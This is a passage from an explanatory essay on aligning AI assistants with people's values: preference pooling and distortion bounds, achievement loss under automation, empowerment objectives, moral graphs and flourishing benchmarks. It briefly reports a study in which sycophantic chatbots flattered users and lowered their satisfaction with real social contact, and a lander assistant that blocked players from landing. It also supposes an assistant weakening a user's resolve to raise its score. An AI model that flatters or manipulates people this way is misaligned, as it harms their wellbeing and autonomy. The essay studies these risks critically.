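Which option has the higher total depends on the 1 in the table. The seven together lose 0.7 when everyone gets comments, so comments have the higher total if each of the three values writing the essay herself at more than about 0.23. But the three may refuse to give any value, just as the translator might refuse to put a value on her promise.

A developer then has to supply the missing value. If he enters 0, or copies the 0.1 that separates the two options for the seven, the finished essay wins. If he enters infinity, the three would win even against seven million people who badly needed finished essays. A moderate guess such as 1 protects the three in this case, but they never agreed to it, and a few more people on the other side would outweigh it. Majority voting doesn't need the value, but the three lose. The data also omit their reason, which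 is that a finished essay would not be theirs.

### How far from average utility

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly such methods can do. They define *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a system could have achieved to the average utility it does achieve. In the essay example, giving everyone finished essays achieves an average utility of 0.42 when 0.65 was possible, a ratio of about 1.5.

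They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. This is about 1.1 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. More data of the same kind doesn't help.

Their proof uses a small minority that cares intensely. At β = 10, suppose that 48 people in a thousand value one kind of reply at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 952 value that reply at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The majority barely cares, so it chooses nearly at random, with a slight lean toward the other replies. The minority almost always chooses the reply it values, which almost exactly offsets that lean. Every comparison therefore splits almost evenly, and the data don't single out the reply that the minority wants. Yet that reply's average utility is about 0.048, five times that of any other.

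One method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of replies that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF does worse, with a distortion of at least roughly β when β is large. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β under the usual requirement that the system stay close to its earlier behaviour. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example in which the requirement leaves the system almost no chance of giving the reply that most people like best. Of the two remaining replies, RLHF picks one that only a tiny minority wants over one that the majority likes a little. Pooling preferences can therefore give a minority too much weight as well as too little.

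These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower on real data. Because the target is average utility, even a method with no distortion would treat a commitment as a quantity to trade off against other people's wishes.

### Separate answers, better votes and protected choices

The simplest remedy is to give different people different things. If the seven get finished essays and the three get comments, total utility is 7 × 0.6 + 3 × 1 = 7.2, more than any single option provides. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows how to train one system that varies its replies by group, using one comparison per person. Separate models would be enough if each person belonged to one group, but people belong to several, and ten overlapping groups can produce over a thousand combinations. The paper's method achieves the best possible distortion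 guarantee for every group at once. When comparisons were simulated from people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

However, the developers must name the groups in advance, and smaller groups require more data. To model a group that makes up 1 per cent of users as accurately as the whole population, the training data must include about a hundred times as many users. That may be practical for people who like to write their own essays, but not for a woman whose commitment is to a dead friend's translation, because the assistant would have to learn about her individually.

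A different voting rule may not help the three either. If everyone chooses consistently, Nash learning always gives out finished essays, because they beat every alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest instead that a reward model estimate a range of scores for each reply, so that developers can see where people disagree. A cautious system could then judge each reply by the low end of its range. This would favour comments, which nobody in the example rates below 0.5, over finished essays, which three people rate at 0. In a test with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, judging replies this way meant that the reward model preferred the harmful answer in 13 per cent of cases, down from 25 per cent. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

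Developers could also leave some choices to the individual, whatever others prefer. For example, each person could decide who writes her own essay. Sen showed that even such a modest right can conflict with what everyone prefers. Suppose Anna would like nobody to use a finished essay, but would rather use one herself than see Ben waste his talent. Ben wants a finished essay, but would rather Anna took one instead. If each decides for themselves, Ben takes one and Anna doesn't, yet both would prefer that only Anna took one. A designer who protects their choices must therefore give up the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall, at least if satisfying any preference counts as a benefit. Dworkin's rule removes this conflict because it ignores Anna's preference about Ben's essay and Ben's preference about hers.

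None of these remedies determines what the assistant should do for someone it knows nothing about. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when the available information about users gives no indication of what they want, tailoring replies can't improve the worst-case guarantee. A shared system therefore still needs a default, and choosing one again raises the question of how to combine people's wishes. Sen and Williams question whether a society needs a single agent that chooses for everyone. People could use assistants from different developers, but each assistant would still need a default for new users.

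Some outcomes also have to be the same for everyone. The mathematician's assistant may leave the theorem for her to prove, but if a colleague publishes a proof that his assistant found, she can no longer be the first to prove it. Her wish that nobody else use an assistant to solve the problem is a preference about what other people do, so Dworkin's rule would give it no weight.

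## Helping people without taking over what they want to do themselves

The mathematician's own assistant can also take away her chance to prove the theorem, for example by giving her a complete proof when she asked for help with one lemma. However capable the assistant becomes, it can serve her wish to prove the theorem herself only by helping her work or staying out of her way.

### The achievement gap

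In March 2016 the Go champion Lee Sedol lost four games out of five to AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind. He retired in November 2019, saying he would no longer be at the top even if he were the number one player. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, begin with his case and argue that many workers face a similar loss. An *achievement gap* opens when people used to achieve something through a task and, after automation, no longer do.

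Danaher and Nyholm argue that an achievement is greater the more valuable the result is, the more it came about through the person rather than luck, the more effort and time she committed to it, and the more voluntarily she acted. They argue that automation tends to lower all of these except voluntariness. Suppose a car factory brings in robots, and some former assembly workers now repair them. Danaher and Nyholm compare these workers to a touring musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't perform. In another factory, people build what an algorithm has designed and lose the creative part of the job. Engineers who design a car for machines to build keep more of the achievement, but few people have such jobs. Even these engineers may lose credit when a machine finds a solution they didn't give it, just as AlphaGo's programmers didn't choose its winning moves.

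Danaher and Nyholm suggest four remedies and see limits to each. Employers could offer more autonomy, training and companionship, but these may mean little to someone whose job is stapling paper. Workers could add a personal touch, such as carvings on machine-made furniture, if customers want it. They could take pride in what their team produces, if their own part is essential. Or people could look for achievement outside work, in sport, art or family life, though automation may reach those too.

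Tigard (2021), in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, shares the general concern but thinks the notion of an achievement gap rests on conceptual ambiguities. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, finds a different ambiguity. Danaher and Nyholm may mean only that automation will remove some achievements, or that it will leave fewer overall. The stronger claim is true only if automation removes more achievements than it creates, and Scripter describes two ways it could create them.

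In an *achievement swap*, a machine takes over one task and frees people for another. An economist told Scripter that software now does the hard calculations that once took up much of his field's time. Economists now spend that time designing statistical models, which is also difficult and more enjoyable. In *achievement spread*, a machine takes over a subordinate task and lets less skilled people reach a more important goal. A rural doctor with a diagnostic program may save patients whose cancer he would otherwise have missed.

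Someone could object that this doctor achieves less because his work has become easier. Scripter accepts that curing people might no longer be an achievement if a device let anyone cure any illness by touch. But he replies that diagnosis is only one part of medicine and the rest stays hard. This reply holds for a program that reads scans, but less well for one that could also choose the treatment and guide the surgery.

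Medicine also suits Scripter's argument because doctors mostly want their patients to recover, whoever gets the credit. The mathematician, however, wants to prove this theorem herself. If the assistant proves it, she might have time for a harder one, but that helps only if the assistant can't prove that one too. Spreading achievement to other people doesn't help her either, since their successes don't replace the one she spent ten years on. Total achievement could rise while she is worse off. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, describes a common response to such worries, that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities. That may satisfy someone who would be happy with a different achievement, but not the mathematician, who wanted this one.

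The philosophers Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther add that people may lose the striving as well as the result, because it is hard to aim seriously at something a machine will supply anyway. If they are right, an assistant could harm the mathematician's project just by being able to finish it, even if she never asks it to.

Nyholm now applies the argument beyond factories. MCML's *Sven Nyholm Featured in Big Think* (2026) summarises his worry that people who hand effortful activities to machines will have fewer chances to develop skills and exercise judgement. Tubali's *The hidden cost of letting AI make your life easier* reports his view that AI adds meaning when it takes over activities people find meaningless, but removes it when it takes over those they find meaningful. He already sees students reading AI summaries instead of demanding texts.

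One of Nyholm's examples is the man who sat opposite Lee Sedol and placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. Nobody credits this man with beating Lee, and Nyholm thinks more and more people may end up in similar roles. In Tubali's account, the man hardly needed to know the rules, but he was actually Aja Huang, a strong amateur player and one of AlphaGo's lead programmers. The example still works because Huang deserves credit for helping to build AlphaGo, not for placing its stones.

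The artist Boris Eldagsen drew a similar distinction in 2023, when he declined a Sony photography prize he had won with a picture made with AI. He said that someone who works this way is at most a "promptographer". Scripter could call this a swap, since a person who spends weeks learning to get the picture she wants from a program may well achieve something, though not in photography.

### Motivation and the feeling of ownership

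Experiments can test how working with AI affects people, though they mostly measure feelings. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 participants, who did ordinary office tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another alone, while others did both alone. AI improved the work people did with it. But when they went on to work alone, their intrinsic motivation (the wish to do a task for its own sake) fell by 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent, according to Fortune (2025).

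An 11 per cent fall would take a motivation rating of 5 on a seven-point scale to about 4.5. The number of participants and the repeated experiments make such a drop credible, but its meaning is less clear because working alone may simply feel dull just after an easier way of working. Few participants can have cared much about a performance review they wrote for an experiment, so the results don't show how a novelist would feel about returning to her own book after a week of help.

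For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. People who used ChatGPT reported the least ownership of their essays, and people without tools reported the most. The ChatGPT users also had trouble quoting accurately from what they had written. Critics have pointed to the study's small sample. Each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual writers could have changed the averages. Only 18 people in all took part in a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users and the people without tools switched conditions. The essays were short exercises on set topics, and the study came out before peer review.

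Even a large study of this kind would not measure authorship. In history C, the mathematician feels that the proof is entirely hers, though none of it is. A novelist can make the opposite mistake and feel like a fraud because a friend suggested her title. Some of the ChatGPT users may have been right to report little ownership, if the program had written most of their essays. To find out, researchers would need a record of how the essays were written.

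### Rewarding a person's influence

Some researchers try to design objectives that distinguish helping from taking over. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, imagine a person who wants to walk down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the other end, or it could move the objects and let her walk. They want a robot that clears the path even if it doesn't know where she is going, so they reward it for her *empowerment*, which measures how much her actions can affect what happens later.

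Write A for the actions she takes over some period and S for the state of the world at the end of it. Empowerment is the most information that A can carry about S:

empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the outcome before he sees her action, and H(S | A) is his remaining uncertainty after he sees it. The maximum is over all the probability distributions she could use to choose her actions.

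Suppose she stands in front of two doors that lead to different places. If she takes each door half the time, the observer starts with log₂ 2 = 1 bit of uncertainty and has none left after seeing her choice, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If the robot unlocks six more doors, each to a new place, her empowerment rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Another door to a place she can already reach would add nothing. Unreliable control lowers her empowerment. With two doors and a one-in-ten chance of ending up behind the wrong one, it is about 0.53 bits.

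Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a simulated person in a grid, with four heavy blocks around her that only the assistant could move. An assistant that inferred her goal from her movements always succeeded when it was choosing between two possible goals and one of them was right. Its success rate fell to 55 per cent when neither was right, and to 50 per cent when any square could be the goal, because it sometimes pushed a block onto the place she wanted to reach. An assistant that maximised her empowerment succeeded every time without considering goals, but she took an average of 4.8 steps to arrive, compared with 2.6 when the goal-inferring assistant had the right goal among its two options.

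Twenty people then steered a spacecraft to a landing site in the game Lunar Lander, together with a program that could override their controls. The program always earned a reward for landing. When the researchers added a small bonus for empowerment, successful landings rose from 17 to 33 per cent, because the program learned to steady the craft so that the player could steer it. Players also rated their own control higher (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of survey questions.

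When the bonus was too large, the program kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing. A craft can go to many more places from the air than from the ground, so a player who wants to land is trying to reduce her options.

Du and colleagues approximated empowerment crudely in the game, by trying ten random continuations and seeing how widely they spread. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a method that works in more complex settings. Their assistant instead maximises *effective empowerment*, the information that a person's actions carry given how she actually behaves, not how she might behave. In a cramped kitchen in Overcooked, a cooking game for two, their assistant and a simulated human scored 91. With the same partner, an assistant that moved at random scored 69, and one using Du and colleagues' 2020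 method scored 5. The 2024 study included no tests with real people.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. Their assistant completes what is predictable and stops where the programmer has a decision to make. Its training examples come from finished programs. A language model estimates the probability of each successive word, and the suggestion ends before the product of those probabilities falls below a set limit. If the limit is 0.8 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.3, the running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.81 and then 0.24. The assistant therefore learns to suggest three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

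Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens, without knowing which was which. Fourteen preferred the new assistant. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the ordinary assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. But it made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary one, so each person accepted about 17 suggestions from the new assistant and 21 from the ordinary one. The new assistant's suggestions were also about half as long, so people probably took less of their code from it, even though most preferred it. The study was small and used competition problems, and some of the preference may be due to fewer interruptions rather than a greater share in the work.

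### Where empowerment fits achievement and commitment badly

Empowerment has an advantage over an objective that rewards results. An assistant that maximises empowerment has a reason to leave the mathematician's options open, including proving the theorem herself, and it needs no theory of achievement to do so. But empowerment measures what she can bring about, and an achievement also requires that she do it. The table compares several novelists, each of whom has eight books in mind.

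| Her situation | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| She can write any of the eight and is equally likely to write each | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| She can write any of them and is certain to write one particular book | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| A binding contract leaves only one book possible | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| She can get any of the eight by pressing a button, and is equally likely to choose each | 3 bits | 3 bits |
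| She gets one of the eight by chance, whatever she does | 0 bits | 0 bits |

On the original definition, a novelist who could write any of the books but never starts has the same 3 bits of empowerment as one who works every day. Effective empowerment does depend on what she does, but it tends to be lower when she is resolved, because, as Ellis and colleagues show, it can't exceed the uncertainty about her next action. If the translator is 99 per cent certain to work on the diary tonight, her choice between working and not working carries at most 0.08 bits. If she is equally likely to do either, it can carry a whole bit. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment could therefore raise it by weakening her resolve to work.

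Her promise alone doesn't reduce her empowerment on the original definition, because she can still break it. Her empowerment falls when she makes the promise harder to break, as she does by giving her neighbour the television cable. Myers and colleagues recognise this danger, noting that a family with a child has fewer choices of holiday, and that nobody wants an assistant to hinder people from having children for that reason.

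A defender can reply that a far-sighted assistant would support commitments that bring more options later. It would encourage a violinist to practise, for example, because years of practice close many options but also open a large repertoire. But finishing the diary brings the translator hardly any new options, and she didn't make the promise to gain them. Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, high effective empowerment guarantees a person some level of success on average, but their proof averages over goals spread evenly across all possible states. That may be reasonable for a stranger, but the translator has already said which outcome she is working towards.

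The button raises a different problem because it gives the novelist control without authorship. A designer could record who wrote each book, so that a book she writes and the same book from the assistant count as different outcomes. With the button available, she could then reach sixteen outcomes, which score 4 bits, and taking away her chance to write would lower the assistant's score. However, a choice of sixteen typefaces for one finished book also scores 4 bits. The measure also doesn't reflect Knell and Rüther's worry that having the button could remove the point of writing.

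Ellis and colleagues' assistant avoids the button by stopping at decisions, but words that a model can predict may still matter to the person writing them. A poet may care most about a last line that a good model could guess. The method could also protect less as models improve. Most steps of a proof may be predictable to a model that can already prove the theorem, so the assistant could write much of the proof before stopping. In the coding experiments, the model that estimated the probabilities was given only the program so far, not the problem the program was meant to solve. This makes the assistant less likely to write too much, though a long enough draft of a proof would reveal the problem anyway.

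### Asking which parts to keep

A simpler remedy is to ask people what they want to do themselves. The mathematician might want to find the strategy and prove the main lemma, but be glad to leave the routine calculations to the assistant. The assistant would then do the calculations and offer no hints about the rest unless she asked.

Ellis and colleagues object that questions interrupt people. The objection is a good one for an assistant that suggests code every few seconds. Asking a ten-second question before each of its 208 suggestions would have taken about 35 minutes, and participants had only 15 minutes with each assistant. But one question at the start of a ten-year project is hardly an interruption.

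She can also say how much help she wants with the parts she keeps. The assistant could check her work, tell her that something is wrong without saying what, give a hint, or supply the answer. History B would have gone differently even if she had only allowed the assistant to check her work. It could have told her that the computer check skipped some cases, and if she had then fixed the gap herself, the finished proof would have been her own.

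Her first answer may be wrong, because a calculation she handed over as routine may contain the idea on which the whole proof depends. The assistant could stop there and offer the task back to her, although the offer would give her a hint about where to look. She may also ask for the complete proof after a bad month. She could tell the assistant in advance to wait a day before granting such a request, which would give her time to reconsider and leave the decision with her.

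In paid work, other people's interests often matter too. A patient wants the right diagnosis even if the doctor would enjoy working it out alone. Danaher and Nyholm admit that employers can't invent tasks just to keep a human touch. Asking workers which tasks they want to keep is easiest to justify when several ways of dividing the work would serve the customer equally well.

An assistant could also combine such questions with empowerment. Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid in which the assistant pursues a person's goal where it knows the goal and otherwise increases her control. Her answers would determine which parts of the work she does herself, and the assistant would remove obstacles to doing them. For Judith, the gifted poet with no time to write, it would do the housework and leave the poems to her.

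## Stating values directly and measuring flourishing

An assistant can ask the mathematician which parts of a proof she wants to keep, because she already knows, but Judith has never had a free hour and might not think to mention poetry. A designer who believes creative work is good for people could instead name it in the objective, without inferring its value from anyone's feelings or choices. The designer must then decide what else to name and how to define each term.

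### Objective interests as a target

Gabriel compares six possible targets for alignment and reaches this option by finding faults in the others. Following instructions literally can produce results nobody wanted, as when King Midas's food turned to gold. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful, and so can the preferences that people's behaviour reveals. Using the preferences people would have if they were better informed doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone can know all the facts, reason well about means and still want to harm herself. Some philosophers answer that it is irrational to spend a life on a worthless aim, such as counting the blades of grass in a field, but Gabriel finds little agreement about which aims are worthless.

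A system could instead promote a person's objective interests, meaning whatever is in fact good for her. Gabriel's examples include health, safety, food, housing, education, autonomy, ties to other people and a sense of self-worth. Such a system wouldn't help people harm themselves, and if it respected everyone's interests, it would be less likely to harm others. He thinks people disagree only moderately about what belongs on the list.

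They may agree partly because the list leaves out the harder cases, including achievement. A sense of self-worth is a feeling, and the mathematician has as much of it in history B, where her proof contains a hidden error, as in history A. Autonomy covers her freedom to try to prove the theorem but not whether she succeeds.

Adding achievement to the list again raises the case of the man who counts grass. On Bradford's account he may achieve a good deal, since an accurate count would be very difficult. A system that also gave weight to his health and friendships might still try to stop him. It might try to stop the translator too, since she spends her evenings translating a dull diary that nobody is waiting to read. It could treat the two differently only if it had information about her promise and counted promises as a reason.

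Gabriel's own objection is that knowing people's interests doesn't settle how a system should choose between people, or whether it should protect nature for its own sake. He prefers to align AI with moral principles, which can combine a person's directions with limits on what the system may do for her. In practice this means aligning it with people's beliefs about value, which differ, so he thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles.

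### From an interview to a graph of values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose a way to collect such beliefs. They find Gabriel's definition of values, as facts about what is good or bad, too vague to use. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion someone uses in choosing that isn't merely a means to something else. A man picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend needs one that is open and wants one where they can talk intimately, but only the second criterion is a value.

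Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, has five steps:

1. A participant picks a question that someone might ask a chatbot. The trial offered three, including one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
2. A chatbot interviews the participant about what an assistant should consider when it answers. If he replies with a slogan, it asks what good thing the slogan protects, or when he has lived by it himself.
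3. The chatbot writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. He edits the card until he is satisfied.
4. He reads three stories, written by the language model GPT-4, in which someone moves from one card's value to another's. He says whether each person became wiser.
5. If most participants agree that the move was wise, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The cards and arrows together form the moral graph.

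A new value is "wiser" here if it makes the old one unnecessary, either by clarifying what was important about the old value or by balancing that value against something else that matters.

The researchers rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm first used for web pages, which gives more weight to support from values that are themselves supported. Suppose one arrow runs from B to A and another from A to D. A and D each receive one arrow, but D's comes from A, which people rank above B. With PageRank's usual settings, the scores of B, A and D are in the ratio 1 : 1.85 : 2.57.

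In the trial, 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and politics produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Each person typically took about 15 minutes. About 89 per cent felt that the process represented them well, and the same share thought that their own value ended up in a fair position. Women who had considered or had an abortion most often described a value called "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as some evidence that the graph can be used to identify relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts beforehand.

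The cards also make vague words more precise. In one illustration, "honesty" becomes three cards, which cover matching claims to the evidence, avoiding misunderstanding, and speaking in a way that feels authentic. "Achievement" would probably divide similarly. One mathematician's card might list "steps I found myself", and another's "moments when I see why the theorem must be true". If both refused a finished proof, an assistant could then tell that their reasons were different.

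That is an improvement over a record of preferences alone, though each card still rests on what a person says about herself in a short conversation, partly in a chatbot's words. A card can direct an assistant's attention to who found each step, but it doesn't help the assistant find out. Trial participants were also asked what a chatbot should consider when advising someone else, which may differ from what makes their own lives go well.

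The judgements of wisdom are a bigger risk for commitments. Suppose GPT-4 wrote a story in which the translator stops worrying about her promise to a dead man and learns to make time for the living. Many readers would probably say that she had become wiser. They might say the same if she learned instead that promises matter most when nobody is watching. Klingefjord and colleagues had the model write each move as a plausible gain in wisdom, and acknowledge that its biases could affect the result. Their graph contained only one small loop, so participants rarely endorsed contradictory moves, but that is weak evidence if GPT-4 rarely wrote the opposite story. A better test would show each story to a different group.

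The trial produced the graph but did not use it to train a model. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest doing this by having people or another model rate the model's replies against the top-ranked card for each situation, but they had not yet tested the method.

### Written principles and richer models of value

Developers already state values in writing. Anthropic trains its models on a constitution, and OpenAI has a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. In constitutional AI, as Klingefjord and colleagues describe it, developers prompt a language model with the principles, and the model uses them to compare possible replies. Those comparisons then serve as training data, much as human judgements do in RLHF. Laukkonen and colleagues add that the model also uses the principles to criticise its own replies. These written principles therefore affect behaviour only through a model's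 interpretation of them.

That reading can be hard to predict. One principle in an early constitution favoured the response "most supportive and encouraging of life, liberty, and personal security". Klingefjord and colleagues had an older Claude model choose the most relevant principle at each turn of a conversation, and it chose this one for an overwhelmed parent whose son hated taking Ritalin. The principle could support the boy's liberty to refuse the drug or the parent's concern for his welfare, and it doesn't specify which comes first.

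Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, give an example closer to achievement. A student asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam, and the model's principles include being helpful. It could supply the answers so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the concepts and leave the answers to her. Adding the principle "support people's achievements" wouldn't settle which response to choose, because passing might seem to be the achievement. They also warn that each added principle can interact with the others in unforeseen ways.

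A capable model may understand what an exam is for. Klingefjord and colleagues say that relying on a model's own sense of words such as "wise" could work, but they worry that nobody could then tell which values the model had learned. Even a good grasp of ordinary language would leave some cases open, such as how many hints a mathematician can take before the proof stops being hers.

Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which specify what can count as a value and how values relate to one another. They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits how sentences can be formed but leaves people free to say what they want. A model might require a value to be part of living well, to belong to an actual human practice, to stay useful from several points of view, or to improve on an earlier value. Values cards are one existing example. Edelman and colleagues concede that most of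 the work is still theoretical.

Unlike a bare ranking of preferences, such a model can record a person's reasons, and a system can use it to decide what to ask. To find out whether someone values integrity, the system should ask about telling the truth when that is unkind, or keeping a promise under pressure. A system without the concept of authorship would have no reason to ask the mathematician who should write her proof.

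The translator is harder to represent. Her promise may not count as a value if values must be part of living well, because she doesn't think her evenings with the diary make her life better. Edelman and colleagues treat promise-keeping as a norm, a shared rule that people can follow without benefiting from it. This explains why she feels bound. But to advise her, a system would need to know when someone whose friend has died is no longer bound by a promise, and people disagree about that.

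### Flourishing and user-chosen goals

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They compare current alignment work to psychology before it began to study happiness and purpose alongside mental illness. They argue that a system that only avoids a list of failures can be safe without doing people much good.

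An obvious objection is that a system that promotes flourishing might be paternalistic, pushing everyone towards its designers' idea of a good life and describing this as help. The translator's assistant, for example, might keep suggesting a dance class. Laukkonen and colleagues share the concern and answer that users and communities should choose the goals. A user should be able to have a system that simply follows instructions, or to authorise one to help her act on her long-term aims. They contrast this "consented guidance" with "technocratic imposition".

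This answer suits people who know what they want. The mathematician can choose a system that protects her chance to prove the theorem, and the translator can choose one that encourages her to finish the diary. But the answer also brings the objective closer to preferences again, since flourishing now depends on the goals each person picks. If Judith has stopped wanting to write and never chooses poetry as a goal, the system has no mandate to suggest it. An objective list theorist would say that she is missing something good whether or not she chooses it.

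A designer could let the system tell Judith about poetry without steering her towards it. The designer would still have to decide what to mention, and how often, to people who have chosen nothing. When someone's wishes on Monday and Thursday conflict, as the translator's do, the system can't follow consent without a way to determine which wish counts.

### What flourishing questionnaires record

Measuring flourishing requires a more definite list. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, uses six domains. According to *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025), he chose the first five in the table because nearly everyone wants them and people value them for their own sake. He added financial stability because it helps sustain the others.

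| Domain | What people report | Closest it comes to achievement or commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and life satisfaction | How happy they usually feel and how satisfied they are with life | Pleasure in a proof, whether or not it is sound |
| Physical and mental health | How good their health is | Nothing direct |
| Meaning and purpose | Whether they understand their purpose and find what they do worthwhile | A belief that the work is worth doing |
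| Character and virtue | Whether they promote good in all circumstances and can give up happiness now for more later | Willingness to make sacrifices |
| Close social relationships | Whether their relationships satisfy them | Contentment with friends, even false ones |
| Financial and material stability | How much they worry about expenses, safety, food and housing | Nothing direct |

None of these questions would distinguish A from B, or from history C, in which the assistant's proof passes as the mathematician's own. The artist in Nozick's example, whose friends only pretend to admire her, would report excellent relationships. The question about giving up happiness comes close to measuring commitment, but it covers only sacrifices that people expect to make them happier later, and the translator doesn't expect that.

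VanderWeele treats work as a pathway to flourishing, along with family, education and religious community. On this approach, finishing a book counts if it makes the novelist happier or gives her a sense of purpose. Yet achievement might well pass his two tests, because many people want it and value it for its own sake.

In *Flourish* (2011), the psychologist Martin Seligman does include accomplishment, alongside positive emotion, engagement, relationships and meaning, because, he argues, people pursue it even when it brings them no pleasure. The PERMA-Profiler, a questionnaire built on his theory, asks how often people achieve the important goals they have set for themselves. This question is about what happened rather than how it felt, but the mathematician would give the same answer in A, B and C because she can report only what she believes.

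One remedy is to use other evidence as well. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes measures of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being that combine questionnaires with behavioural, administrative and contextual data. Achievement is not one of its six headings, although its account of flourishing mentions creativity and agency. A publication record could show that a mathematician had done more than feel successful, but it would still list the proofs in B and C under her name and contain nothing about the translator's diary.

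Ruan and colleagues also propose a "Return on Flourishing", which compares how well people do with and without an AI system, relative to its costs and risks. If an assistant took over the mathematician's work as in C, and she would otherwise have proved the theorem herself, these measures might show no loss.

Such measures can still reveal harms that people's choices don't show. Ruan and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim and others, who assigned people for three weeks to chatbots that differed in how sycophantic they were. People with the more sycophantic chatbots became less satisfied with their in-person social contact but were more likely to return to the chatbot. A system that learned from their return visits would have counted the flattery as a success. Self-reports revealed the harm in this case because people could feel the difference.

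Any such index also needs weights. Suppose a writer's life scores 9 for achievement and 4 for happiness if she does her own work, but 2 for achievement and 9 for happiness if an assistant does it. With equal weights, doing her own work scores higher, by 6.5 to 5.5. If achievement gets less than about 42 per cent of the total weight, delegation scores higher. Ruan and colleagues say that the public should help to set such weights, and they want safeguards so that gains in one area can't hide serious losses in another. Those safeguards would protect achievement only if it had a score of its own. Ruan and colleagues don't consider their measure ready to serve as a reward function for an AI system.

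### Scoring models on flourishing

Hilliard and colleagues turned VanderWeele's domains into a test for language models, the Flourishing AI Benchmark. They worked with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith groups, and added a seventh dimension, faith and spirituality. The first version had 1,229 questions. More than three quarters had a correct answer, and many of these came from existing exams, so a model's score for meaning depended partly on philosophy questions and its score for health partly on anatomy questions. Other language models, acting as experts in each dimension, graded answers to the open questions using a yes-or-no checklist, with items such as whether the answer was actionable.

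The benchmark scores each dimension on factual questions, open questions and relevant remarks in answers on other subjects. It multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so a low score reduces the result more than it would in an ordinary average. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 74, 43 and 25 on faith, which gives 43, while an ordinary average would give 47. Its overall score of 72, calculated in a similar way from all seven dimensions, was the highest among the 28 models tested in July 2025. No model reached the target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary.

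This formula still leaves the problem of choosing a list. Without the added faith dimension, o3's overall score would have been 78. The benchmark has no achievement dimension, and adding one would have changed the scores again. Its scoring could even penalize a model for protecting someone's own work, because a reply that doesn't answer the request gets the same minimum score as a harmful one. If the student asked for her exam answers and the model simply declined, it could score zero. An explanation that left the answers to her would probably score higher.

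In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) show how much the scores depend on what the judges mean by flourishing. They cut the benchmark to 807 questions and scored 20 models in December 2025 by two sets of criteria, one meant to suit people of many outlooks and one specifically Christian. The average score was 78 under the general criteria and 61 under the Christian ones. Scores for faith dropped by 31 points and scores for health by 5.

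The two sets of criteria can also favour different attitudes to achievement. For a question from somebody who has a successful career but feels empty, the reply that does well on the general criteria suggests reflecting on personal values and perhaps building something lasting, while the one that does well on the Christian criteria suggests treating success as "a stewardship rather than an achievement". Skytland and colleagues also hold that sacrifice and obedience can be part of a flourishing life, which fits the translator better than questions about satisfaction do. They don't present the Christian criteria as binding on everyone, but a developer who wanted a single flourishing score would still have to choose between the two sets.

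More recent models have not closed the gap. Gloo tested 36 of them on the Christian version in June 2026, and none scored above 78. The average scores were 50 for faith, 59 for meaning and 61 for character. According to Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), when the judges switched to the Christian criteria, scores fell least for OpenAI's GPT-5 family and dropped significantly for all of Anthropic's models.

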